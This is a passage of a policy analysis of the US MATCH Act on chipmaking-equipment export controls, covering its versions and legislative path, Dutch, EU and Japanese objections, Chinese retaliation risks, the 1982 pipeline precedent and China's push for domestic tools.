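The bill extends the powers Washington already claims over foreign goods to their limit. It covers goods made with American technology, goods with any controlled American content, and goods containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American tools. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip, so the bill would cover nearly all of them. Officials could also restrict the supply of parts. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego, and the Commerce Department could forbid their use in machines bound for China.

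The bill defines servicing just as broadly, as any help given in person or remotely, including repairs, software updates, training, troubleshooting and maintenance advice. The definition would cover an ASML engineer in the Netherlands talking a Chinese technician through a repair.

Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that allies were taking concrete steps towards matching controls. Once an ally had adopted matching controls, Washington could lift its own controls on that country's exports. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules. The law would expire after five years.

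### How the versions differ

Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with Republican Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. The bill describes a diplomatic agreement, with "positive incentives" for allies, as the best way to align controls. The two bills differ in an important way in what happens when an ally refuses, although ChinaTalk treats them as identical in substance and different mainly in tone.

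If the Netherlands has not acted when the 150 days run out, the House bill would impose American controls unless officials can certify that all the allies have complied. The Senate bill would impose them only if officials certify that they have exhausted diplomacy with the Netherlands and that more delay would materially undermine US security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government could delay the Senate bill's certification. That would break the law's deadline, but Congress has few quick ways to force officials to certify.

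The House Foreign Affairs Committee worked from a softer draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The main differences are these:

| | House bill, as introduced | Senate bill, as introduced | House committee draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of equipment and facilities | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
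| One-time extension | up to 90 days | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Licences for sales | policy of denial | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | policy of denial | policy of denial | licence required, no clear policy of denial |
| If an ally does not act | US controls follow | US controls follow if officials certify that diplomacy has failed | US controls follow |
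| Expiry | after 5 years | none | after 5 years |

A presumption of denial is somewhat looser than a policy of denial, because officials start from a refusal but can approve an application if the company makes a good enough case. The change to servicing could be much bigger, because ASML could keep working on its machines in China for as long as it got licences.

The committee draft does not make clear how strictly it would limit servicing. It requires officials to certify each year that applications to service machines in the listed facilities face "the same standard". That could mean the presumption of denial that the preceding clause applies to sales, or only that the United States and its allies must judge applications alike.

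The draft could also restrict spare parts. It still requires Washington to prohibit exports to listed facilities from any ally that fails to act, and it defines the covered goods broadly enough to include a replacement laser or lens. An ASML engineer might therefore be allowed to repair a machine at SMIC but unable to bring in the part. ChinaTalk considers the bill too vague to tell whether laser suppliers could keep delivering, and expects the administration to enforce no more than it must.

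### From April to December

Lawmakers first narrowed the bill to satisfy industry by dropping a China-wide ban on cryogenic etching tools. These tools, made by Lam and Tokyo Electron, cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Reuters report, called the change somewhat cosmetic because existing controls already kept the tools from Chinese chipmakers.

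On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill was one of 22 before the committee that day, nearly all about export controls. Michael McCaul, a former committee chairman, spoke for the bill, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026).

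A bill that clears a committee can still wait indefinitely for a vote of the full House, so supporters looked for another bill that Congress was certain to pass. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy act, every year for more than half a century. In June Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the House version for fiscal 2027. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240-day deadline and the softer rule on servicing. It also directed officials to consult allies when drawing up the lists and let them keep their certifications confidential. Confidentiality might help an ally willing to tighten its controls but reluctant to be seen giving in to Washington.

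In July, the managers of the Senate's defence bill planned to include the MATCH Act in their package of amendments, along with two bills on AI chip exports, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) called this a big win for China hawks, but warned that much about the bill was still in flux. Rocco welcomed the step on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's report for the South China Morning Post, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

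The main remaining obstacle was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the Pakistani site Paktechstan that draws partly on Bloomberg, reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed and that leaders expected to release the defence act within days. A Taiwanese report of 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), said that Congress hoped to vote before the end-of-year recess.

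The compromise that Faisal describes combines the Senate's deadline with the House committee's approach to servicing. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls. ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban. If the president signed such a law on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027. A 90-day extension, if the final text allows one, would move the deadline to 28 August.

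This matters for Fouquet's argument about hope. He and Dassen spent the autumn warning about a bill that, as people then described it, would end ASML's servicing in China. Under a licence rule, a Chinese fab could still hope to keep its machines running, but it would depend on officials in Washington as well as in The Hague. If Washington refused most applications, the fab would be little better off than under a ban.

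Congress could still drop the MATCH Act from the defence act. Faisal recalls that in 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's version. But if the final text includes the MATCH Act, President Trump could stop it only by vetoing the entire defence act.

### American toolmakers and the White House

Applied Materials, Lam and KLA could both gain and lose from the bill. It would stop foreign companies from earning money on servicing that the three are not allowed to offer. This matters most against Tokyo Electron, which competes with Applied and Lam in deposition and etching. But the bill would also put more of their own products under strict controls, and China is a huge market for them. Lam earned $2.28 billion there in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, or 43 per cent of its revenue, according to The Next Web, though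 it expected the share to fall below 30 per cent in 2026. ChinaTalk therefore exaggerates in saying that American companies have "watched from the sidelines" while others made money in China.

The Next Web also reports that Applied expected to lose $600–710 million of Chinese revenue in fiscal 2026. That fiscal year ended in October, before the MATCH Act could have taken effect, so the figure does not measure the bill's cost.

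The cryogenic etching change suggests that the industry has tried to narrow the list of controlled tools. The House committee draft also protects American toolmakers by barring officials from using the deadline extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Under another clause, the bill does not direct officials to impose controls that the allies don't match. An American toolmaker that has already lost business to unmatched controls would probably find these clauses the most attractive part of the bill.

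The Trump administration has not led this effort. According to ChinaTalk, it had not substantively updated the controls on chips or chipmaking equipment since December 2024, and had even considered loosening them. When European officials complained about the MATCH Act, the White House replied only that the bill was Congress's own initiative, a senior European official said in the report by 葉. That reply does not commit the president to supporting or opposing the bill.

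The MATCH Act may also be convenient for Trump. If it passes, Chinese negotiators could no longer ask him to trade away the controls on lithography machines in return for, say, rare earths. ChinaTalk points out that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the lead economic negotiator with China, once thanked Congress for a different China law because it let him refer Chinese complaints "to the Hill". Congress similarly constrained an administration that wanted better relations with Moscow in 1974, when the Jackson–Vanik amendment denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms. Moscow could not simply bargain the restriction away with the White House.

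The administration could still enforce the law weakly, and Beijing might retaliate against the United States regardless of which branch of government was responsible. ChinaTalk's description of the controls as nearly permanent fits only the Senate version. Under the House texts, the obligation to keep them would lapse after five years unless Congress renewed it.

### What a delay would be worth

A ban can be worthwhile for its supporters even if it makes China build its own machines sooner. Suppose that Chinese fabs make 100 units of advanced chips a year with ASML's machines, and that good Chinese immersion machines would arrive in ten years if ASML kept selling. Once they arrive, foreign controls matter less and output rises to 120. Now suppose that a ban cuts output by *d* units a year, but brings the Chinese machines forward so that they arrive after *T* years. Over the ten years, the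 ban reduces China's total output if:

d × T > 20 × (10 − T)

The left side is what China loses while it waits, and the right side is what it gains by having its own machines early. With these invented figures, the ban needs to cut output by the following amounts:

| Chinese machines arrive after | The ban reduces total output if it cuts yearly output by more than |
|---|---|
| 9 years | 2% |
| 7 years | 9% |
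| 5 years | 20% |
| 3 years | 47% |

If China doubled its efforts, as Fouquet predicts, and that halved the time, the ban would have to cut output by a fifth to come out ahead. Doubling research spending rarely halves the time needed, so the true threshold is probably lower. It is lower still for anyone who thinks AI will matter most in the next few years, because they would give more weight to chips China fails to make in 2028 than to extra chips it makes in 2034.

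The sum leaves out everything after the tenth year, the period Fouquet mostly worries about. A five-year head start could let a Chinese toolmaker sell abroad much sooner, and Western export controls would not cover those sales.

The result also depends on how much a ban would cut Chinese output. FDD Action hopes a ban would make Huawei's fleet obsolete, which implies a very large cut. ChinaTalk expects a smaller one, partly because the engineers who service these machines in China are mostly local and could keep doing so for new employers.

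### The reply to Fouquet

Supporters answer Fouquet most directly by arguing that China is already determined to replace foreign machines, so selling to it won't stop it from trying. In April, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, released a report titled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". It describes how China uses legal and illegal means to build its own chip production, and recommends passing the MATCH Act, according to the select committee's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

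Even if all of that is true, it addresses only part of ASML's warning. A ban may not change Beijing's determination, but it would still push Chinese fabs to buy and improve local machines they now avoid.

Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, relies more on the difficulty of the technology. In the committee's announcement of the April vote, he said that China can't make its own chips without foreign tools and probably won't be able to for years. This is too sweeping. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level that advanced chips require, and that the bill could speed up their adoption. It considers lithography the exception, because losing ASML's machines might stop China's advanced chipmaking for some years. ChinaTalk finds the argument that controls speed up Chinese substitution weak overall, but its account of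 etching and deposition partly supports that argument.

The bill's provisions against Chinese toolmakers may be a better answer to ASML's warning than any of its sponsors' speeches. The House bill as introduced names Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), a Chinese lithography company, and several makers of other tools, and says that such companies should not benefit from American or allied components. The committee draft lists electrostatic chucks (which hold wafers in place), deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers as possible items for control. If Chinese lithography machines still depend on imported parts like these, the bill would make the machines harder to build even as it brought their makers new customers.

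Controls on parts work only while the parts are hard to replace. A control on foreign lasers would create a protected market for Chinese ones, just as a control on foreign lithography machines would for Chinese machines. ChinaTalk names a Beijing company, RSLaser, that might take over the supply of light sources, and describes a busy trade in parts from unauthorised suppliers. The argument that controls give Chinese firms customers and practice therefore applies to component makers too, though their task may be easier than building a whole machine.

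葉 reports that Ricketts defends the bill as necessary to curb China's domestic chip ecosystem. That ecosystem includes both chipmakers and toolmakers, and Fouquet argues that a ban may hurt the chipmakers while helping the toolmakers. Ricketts can achieve his goal if the shortage of machines weakens SMIC and Huawei so much that they can't support local toolmakers. But if they still make money on older chips, or the state covers their losses, they can keep buying and testing Chinese machines for years.

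The bills as introduced also make no allowance for China succeeding in building its own machines. Their test is whether China could make a comparable tool on the day the law took effect, and they list immersion machines regardless of the result. If a Chinese company were selling good immersion machines by 2029, the law would still keep ASML out of the Chinese market, protecting the competitor Fouquet warned about. The House bill would at least expire in the early 2030s.

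Chinese fabs would also have time to stock up. The sponsors anticipated this and required officials who extend the deadline to explain how they have prevented stockpiling. But the bills do not themselves stop ASML's sales during the first 150 or 240 days, so some of the delay supporters hope for could be lost before the controls begin.

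## The allied governments' case for setting their own controls

The Dutch government objects to the MATCH Act mainly because the Act would let the United States decide what a Dutch company may export. This objection doesn't depend on Fouquet's forecast that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmakers. The government agrees that some sales of chipmaking machines to China are a security risk, and it already requires licences for the most capable machines.

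### What the Dutch accept and what they reject

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), wrote in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, his answers to parliament on 12 May, that the Netherlands shares its partners' concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. He wrote that national security is the decisive consideration in export control, but that each country is responsible for its own export laws. The cabinet therefore opposes applying the bill to what companies do outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quotes a Dutch foreign ministry spokesperson who called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

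The two countries also judge licence applications differently. According to Sjoerdsma, European rules on goods with both civilian and military uses commit the Netherlands to treating all destinations alike and deciding each application on its merits. He wrote that an export control is not an export ban. The MATCH Act would have the Dutch single out China and refuse licences by default.

In practice the gap is narrower, because the Dutch government has kept every EUV machine out of China without a law that names China. It could refuse licences for the NXT:1980i in the same way, one application at a time, and American officials who wanted to avoid a quarrel might accept that as matching controls.

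Sjoerdsma also said that broad restrictions could reduce Dutch companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable. A member of parliament asked whether a servicing ban might expose ASML to claims for breach of contract. Sjoerdsma did not estimate that risk in his reply of 15 June (*Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026) and said that the bill's impact would depend on the detailed rules and exemptions.

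Neither set of answers relies on ASML's warning about a Chinese rival. Dutch members of parliament came closer to it in December, when they wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's warning and the case for national control can support different policies, because if Fouquet is right, a ban the Dutch chose would push China just as hard to build its own machines as one Washington imposed.

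### From lobbying to open protest

Prime Minister Rob Jetten, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen and Sjoerdsma first raised their objections in the spring, while the Dutch king and queen were visiting the United States. *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* (van Gerven, 2026) reported that Sjoerdsma went back to Washington in June to see Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. He was mainly irritated after the talks, according to *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026).

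That month Bloomberg also reported that American officials were worried that EUV technology might have reached China. In July, Sjoerdsma (2026) answered questions about this in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, telling parliament that the authorities had no reason to take enforcement action. He agreed that Dutch controls should not follow unproven allegations or foreign pressure.

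The protest became much louder in late November, once the bill looked likely to pass. In *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Reiners (2026) attributes the change to a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China, which strengthened the hawks in Washington.

On 25 November Berendsen told reporters in Beijing that his priority was to stop the bill from passing. He did not want "unilateral decisions with extraterritorial effect", according to 申's Chinese version of his remarks, and he declined to speculate about the damage to ASML. He was also letting his Chinese hosts know that the Dutch had not asked for the bill.

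The next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He added that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to become law, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. In the same debate, members from nine parties signed a motion calling on Congress not to pass the bill "in this form". The parties ranged from the Socialists to the right-wing JA21, and of those present only Geert Wilders's PVV did not sign, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026).

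Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December, standing beside President Emmanuel Macron on the day France and the Netherlands hosted a technology summit there. Parliament's letter to Congress followed on 3 December. Dutch members of parliament rarely write directly to another country's legislature, and they warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026). On 4 December Jetten announced that the cabinet would also send a letter. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) quotes him as saying that existing rules and agreements made the bill unnecessary, and that Europe should be able to decide its own economic future.

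The words "in this form" don't rule out a bill the Dutch could accept. They probably wouldn't accept the compromise that congressional leaders reached in early December, because ASML would still need Washington's permission to service its machines, a requirement the Dutch call unacceptable.

### Brussels, Berlin and Tokyo

EU trade ministers discussed the bill on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, and several ministers raised the matter with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. This account comes from *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, relays a Politico report.

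Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing. He also said that European controls work and that there is "no leakage", but Congress objects mostly to sales and servicing that the Dutch government openly allows.

Germany has suppliers to protect. ZEISS, ASML's optics supplier, warned that the American measures would place a disproportionate burden on European companies. Xinhua also names Trumpf, but Trumpf has less to lose directly because its main product for ASML is the laser that vaporises tin in EUV machines, which ASML already can't sell to China.

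Reiners says that Europe and the US differ over aims as well as law. European governments have become more hostile to Beijing over industrial overcapacity and supply chains, but they do not want to undermine China's AI sector. Europe even benefits from Chinese AI models, which compete with the closed models of American labs. Free negotiations between equals would therefore probably produce weaker controls than Congress wants.

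According to 葉, the Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure as ASML. Tokyo Electron could lose its servicing work in advanced Chinese fabs, and Nikon could lose its sales of immersion machines in China. Canon makes only less advanced lithography machines, so the bill would affect it mainly at the Chinese plants on the American list. Most of the public protest has nevertheless come from Europe.

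Japan also matters to the Dutch because Nikon could take the orders if The Hague stopped sales of immersion machines and Tokyo did not. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the other. A common American deadline would address this, because Washington would impose controls on whichever country held out. This is probably the best practical argument for Washington forcing its allies to act.

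Voluntary talks have solved the same problem before, though slowly. The Dutch regulation of 2023 came out almost nine months after the American rules, while the MATCH Act would allow about five months.

### The fear of Chinese retaliation

Sjoerdsma refused to speculate about how China might respond to the bill, but he told parliament about a decree that Beijing issued on 7 April, five days after the House bill appeared. The decree allows China to respond to foreign extraterritorial laws it considers unlawful with countermeasures that can also apply outside China. Beijing has also announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help to carry out such laws.

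ASML could then face American penalties for servicing a machine in Shanghai and Chinese penalties for refusing to. In October, IO+ relayed a warning from the Dutch financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that both countries might put pressure on the company.

Chinese retaliation against the United States has hurt Europe before. In April 2025 China answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to exports to all countries, and within about two months some European car-parts makers had shut production lines because they had run out of magnets. That October China also claimed control over some foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with American technology. It suspended that rule the following month in a truce with the United States.

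Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to give itself a veto over the company's main decisions. In *Vragen van de leden Kouwenhouven en Saris*, the economy minister, Karremans (2025), told parliament that he had intervened because of specific actions by Nexperia's chief executive.

On 4 October Beijing banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finish most of its chips. The chips are cheap and simple, but a car contains hundreds of them, and Honda had to halt a plant in Mexico. China began to grant exemptions in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

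The dispute was still going on in mid-2026. *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs* (Xu, 2026) reports that Nexperia stayed out of a Dutch trade mission to China in July because it was in a legal battle with Wingtech. Xu's source said that the executives who agreed to go, including some from ASML, did so on the condition that Sjoerdsma not bring up human rights or arms sales to Taiwan. China had earlier imposed sanctions on him for criticising its treatment of people in Xinjiang.

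The Nexperia dispute showed that Beijing can cause shortages within weeks and that the Dutch find them hard to bear. It is a weaker guide to how Beijing would respond to the MATCH Act, because the Dutch government had chosen on its own to act against Nexperia's Chinese owner. Reiners thinks Beijing would readily punish the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing Chinese customers' machines, to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. But punishing a government that had publicly fought the bill would also show other governments that they gain nothing by resisting Washington.

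For now, Beijing is mostly offering encouragement. Its commerce minister, Wang Wentao, called for secure chip supply chains during the July visit (Li, 2026, *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access during Dutch trade mission*). In November, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Berendsen that China valued the Netherlands as a "gateway" to Europe (Zhang, 2026, *Dutch FM concludes China visit amid efforts to adjust China ties*).

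The threat of retaliation also gives the Dutch government a reason not to adopt the matching controls that the bill's sponsors want. China can blame the Dutch for controls they adopt themselves, but if they refuse and the United States imposes its own, Dutch ministers can truthfully say that the decision was not theirs. ASML would lose the business either way, but Dutch farmers and carmakers' suppliers might be safer if the controls were American.

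### The Soviet pipeline precedent

Europeans have defeated an American export rule of this kind before. ChinaTalk cites the Reagan administration's attempt in 1982 to stop a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. After the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981, the administration barred American companies from supplying equipment for the project. In June 1982, having barely consulted its allies, it extended the ban to those companies' foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that made American-designed equipment under licence.

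European governments sympathised with Washington over Poland but told their companies to carry on. Britain used a law against foreign interference in trade to forbid several of its companies from obeying the American order. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and Washington responded by cutting the subsidiary off from American goods and technology.

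Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, refused to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union because new US rules forbade it. In September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered the company to deliver, finding that international law gave the United States no jurisdiction over the sale.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, five months after extending them. He presented this as part of an understanding with the allies to tighten control of strategic exports to the Soviet Union. The episode supports the Dutch view that Washington achieves more by reaching agreement with its allies than by giving them orders. It also shows that European governments can win such a dispute if they act together.

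ASML, however, is in a weaker position than the turbine makers of 1982. Several of those companies already had the American parts they needed or could get them from a French licensee. ASML needs a steady supply of American components, such as Cymer's light sources. If Washington barred Cymer from shipping them for machines bound for China, it would be controlling exports from its own territory, so the Dutch principle that each country sets its own export rules would not protect ASML. ASML would have to turn to Gigaphoton, a Japanese supplier, and hope that Tokyo allowed the sales.

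Washington can't easily use its harshest penalty against ASML, which is to cut the company off from American technology altogether. That would stop production of the EUV machines that make nearly all advanced AI chips, including those for American companies. In 1982, by contrast, the United States could punish Dresser's French subsidiary with little harm to itself.

ChinaTalk also argues that European leaders considered the pipeline vital because it would make them less dependent on OPEC oil, whereas the MATCH Act threatens the income of particular companies. That contrast somewhat understates the Dutch interest, since ASML is the most valuable listed company in Europe. But ASML has more orders than it can fill in 2026, and ending its sales to SMIC would not leave Dutch households without heating, so governments may well resist less strongly than they did over the pipeline.

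### The American reply

Supporters of the bill answer that Washington has already tried persuasion. ChinaTalk notes that American officials have been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese since the Biden administration. On this view, the 150-day deadline allows one more attempt at diplomacy, whereas Reagan's order came almost without warning.

The talks partly succeeded, producing the Dutch regulation of 2023, which the Netherlands has since extended. The two sides still disagree about older machines and servicing. Congress treats this disagreement as a broken promise, but the Dutch may simply have reached a different judgement.

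But the history of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i supports Congress's position. The United States restricted the two models unilaterally, and less than a year later the Dutch introduced their own licence requirement for them. An American official could reasonably conclude that the Dutch tend to match US rules once they are in force.

ChinaTalk also argues that the Dutch and Japanese governments already accept some American jurisdiction. Where their own enforcement falls short, they have implicitly allowed Washington to use the Foreign Direct Product Rule against smuggling of banned tools through other countries. This weakens any claim that such rules are always unacceptable, but it doesn't settle the present dispute. In the smuggling cases the United States is helping to enforce a ban that the allies share, whereas under the MATCH Act it would be overruling a licence that the Dutch government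 had granted.

ChinaTalk expects the damage to alliances to be modest. Allies have put up with American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO, and a dispute over export licences is small by comparison. Reiners expects a backlash that would strengthen anti-American and pro-Chinese politicians in Europe. Both could be right, since resentment can build up over several disputes even if no single one breaks an alliance.

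### How Europe could resist

If the bill passes, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it, work with the EU to limit the effects, and consider countermeasures, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026). The request may work for a while. Reiners points out that the White House could decide how strictly to apply the law, and that Trump wants good relations with Xi Jinping. But ASML would then depend on the current administration's leniency, and a more hawkish successor could start enforcing the law at any time.

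Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that European law offers several ways to soften the effect of other countries' extraterritorial rules. He did not name them or say which he might use. The best known is the EU's blocking statute of 1996, which forbids European companies from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The EU would have to add the MATCH Act to the annex for the statute to cover it.

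The statute has a poor record against determined American pressure. In 2018 the EU extended it to cover renewed American sanctions on Iran, but the French oil company Total still pulled out of the country because it could not risk losing access to American finance. The statute might make matters worse for ASML, which would have to obey Washington, and so break European law, to keep getting American parts.

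A newer regulation, the anti-coercion instrument of 2023, is aimed at governments instead of companies. If a foreign country uses trade measures to force a policy choice on a member state, the EU can respond with measures such as tariffs or limits on public contracts. A qualified majority of member states, meaning at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the EU's population, must first agree that coercion is taking place. The Netherlands and the five governments that backed it on 30 November represent about 45 per cent of the population and would need at least nine more countries. Governments would also find it much harder to vote for a trade fight with the United States than to support a Dutch complaint.

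The procedure is also slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the member states then have about two more to decide, so a case opened on the day the MATCH Act became law could outlast the 150-day deadline.

The Dutch have one strong source of leverage. Their licence rule isn't limited to China, so the government could in principle hold up deliveries to fabs in Arizona or Texas. That would quickly get Washington's attention, but it would also hurt ASML's most important customers and invite American retaliation against a small country that relies on the United States for its defence.

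The Dutch government could take a quieter course, as it did in 2024, and write enough of the American restrictions into Dutch law to regain control of licensing. ASML would then apply to The Hague instead of Washington, and the government could say that it still set its own controls. How much of its Chinese business ASML kept would depend on how strictly American officials checked that Dutch decisions matched their own.

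## China's drive for its own equipment before and after the controls

The Chinese government set out to replace foreign chipmaking machines more than a decade before the recent American controls. Chinese fabs mostly kept buying the best foreign machines they could get until US actions in 2018 and 2019 made them doubt that the supply would last. The controls therefore probably brought Chinese toolmakers customers that government plans had failed to win for them.

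### What Beijing says

When the House committee approved the MATCH Act in April, the Chinese commerce ministry, MOFCOM, said China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and abusing export controls" and warned that the bill would disrupt global chip supply chains. The foreign ministry made the same complaint in May, on the morning Trump arrived in Beijing for a summit, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. Chinese state media call the US claim to authority over Dutch exports "long-arm jurisdiction", as in People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

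State media go further than the ministries and argue that controls help China. The Global Times article *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026) carried the claim that restrictions "only lead to stronger China". In May, the same newspaper's *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) quoted Liu Gang, an economist at a Chinese AI research institute, on technological self-reliance: "With or without external blockades, this goal will be achieved."

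Liu's claim is hard to reconcile with the headline. If China will reach the goal anyway, controls can at most change the date. Beijing also has less reason to fight the controls if they make China stronger. It would want Congress to believe that the bill will backfire even if it won't.

Plans written for Chinese officials are a better guide to what the government wants. The outline of the five-year plan for 2026–30 calls for "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies", and Global Times lists integrated circuits first among the fields concerned.

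### Plans and money before the controls

State-backed investors set up SMEE, the lithography company named in the House bill, in Shanghai in 2002. In 2006, a national science and technology plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and created "mega projects" to pursue it, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. One of these, known in China as the 02 Special Project, began funding work on chipmaking equipment in 2008. The first national chip fund, usually called the Big Fund, followed in September 2014 with just under 139 billion yuan, or about $22 billion.

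In 2015 the government published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan for upgrading Chinese industry. CSIS lists the targets for chipmaking equipment:

| Deadline | Target |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Chinese companies supply half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes |
| 2020 | Chinese companies supply half of the 90 nm lithography machines |
| 2025 | Chinese companies supply 30 per cent of the equipment for 20–14 nm processes |
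| 2025 | China makes its own immersion DUV machines |
| 2030 | China makes its own EUV machines |

The government therefore wanted Chinese immersion and EUV machines when ASML could still hope to sell both to Chinese customers. This suggests that being unable to buy foreign machines is not Beijing's only reason for wanting its own.

Beijing had some reason to worry about supply even then. According to CSIS, the United States had for decades tried to keep China behind the frontier by restricting sales of the most advanced equipment, a policy stated explicitly in a 2002 government review. The roadmap gives national security as one of its aims. The controls of 2019 and 2022 were much harsher than these earlier restrictions.

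The first Big Fund invested mostly in chip factories and gave toolmakers only a small share. The state's main investments in toolmakers came from the second fund, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That fund opened in October 2019 with 204 billion yuan, five months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Officials may have planned the change beforehand, but the timing is consistent with the government having wanted its own tools for years and starting to fund them adequately once it felt threatened.

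CSIS argues that generous state support came before the controls, and mentions the $1.3 billion that Naura, China's largest toolmaker, received in 2021. But Huawei and SMIC were both on the Entity List by then, so that payment could equally be a response to American pressure. The Big Fund's investment in AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching machines, is better evidence because it dates from 2015.

Planning achieved little in lithography. By 2024 SMEE had only 4 per cent of the world market for i-line machines, according to CSET. These machines use light of 365 nanometres and print much coarser features than the roadmap's target of 90 nanometres by 2020.

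### Why the fabs changed suppliers

*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (Reuters, 2025) quotes a former Naura employee as saying that fabs like SMIC preferred American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance". In this account, that changed only when the 2023 export restrictions left the fabs no choice.

State ownership did little to stop Chinese companies from buying foreign equipment. Moolenaar's House Select Committee on the CCP found that most of the big foreign toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024 came from state-owned companies. The government had been telling industry to use Chinese equipment since at least 2015, but these companies still needed equipment that could make working chips.

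Chinese views of foreign suppliers began to change in April 2018, when the United States barred American companies from selling chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. CSIS reports that Chinese leaders treated the ban as a turning point. The next month, Pony Ma, the chairman of the internet company Tencent, said that advanced mobile payments were worth little without chips and operating systems to run them on.

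In 2019, the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factory. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but the company was preparing because it thought it might be cut off.

YMTC's campaign is probably the best evidence for Fouquet's claim that export controls push China to build its own machines. The government's goal had not changed in 2019, but the risk of losing American suppliers had risen, and YMTC responded by forming partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. But the campaign aimed to replace American equipment, and Japanese or Dutch machines could also have done that. The MATCH Act would close off those alternatives too.

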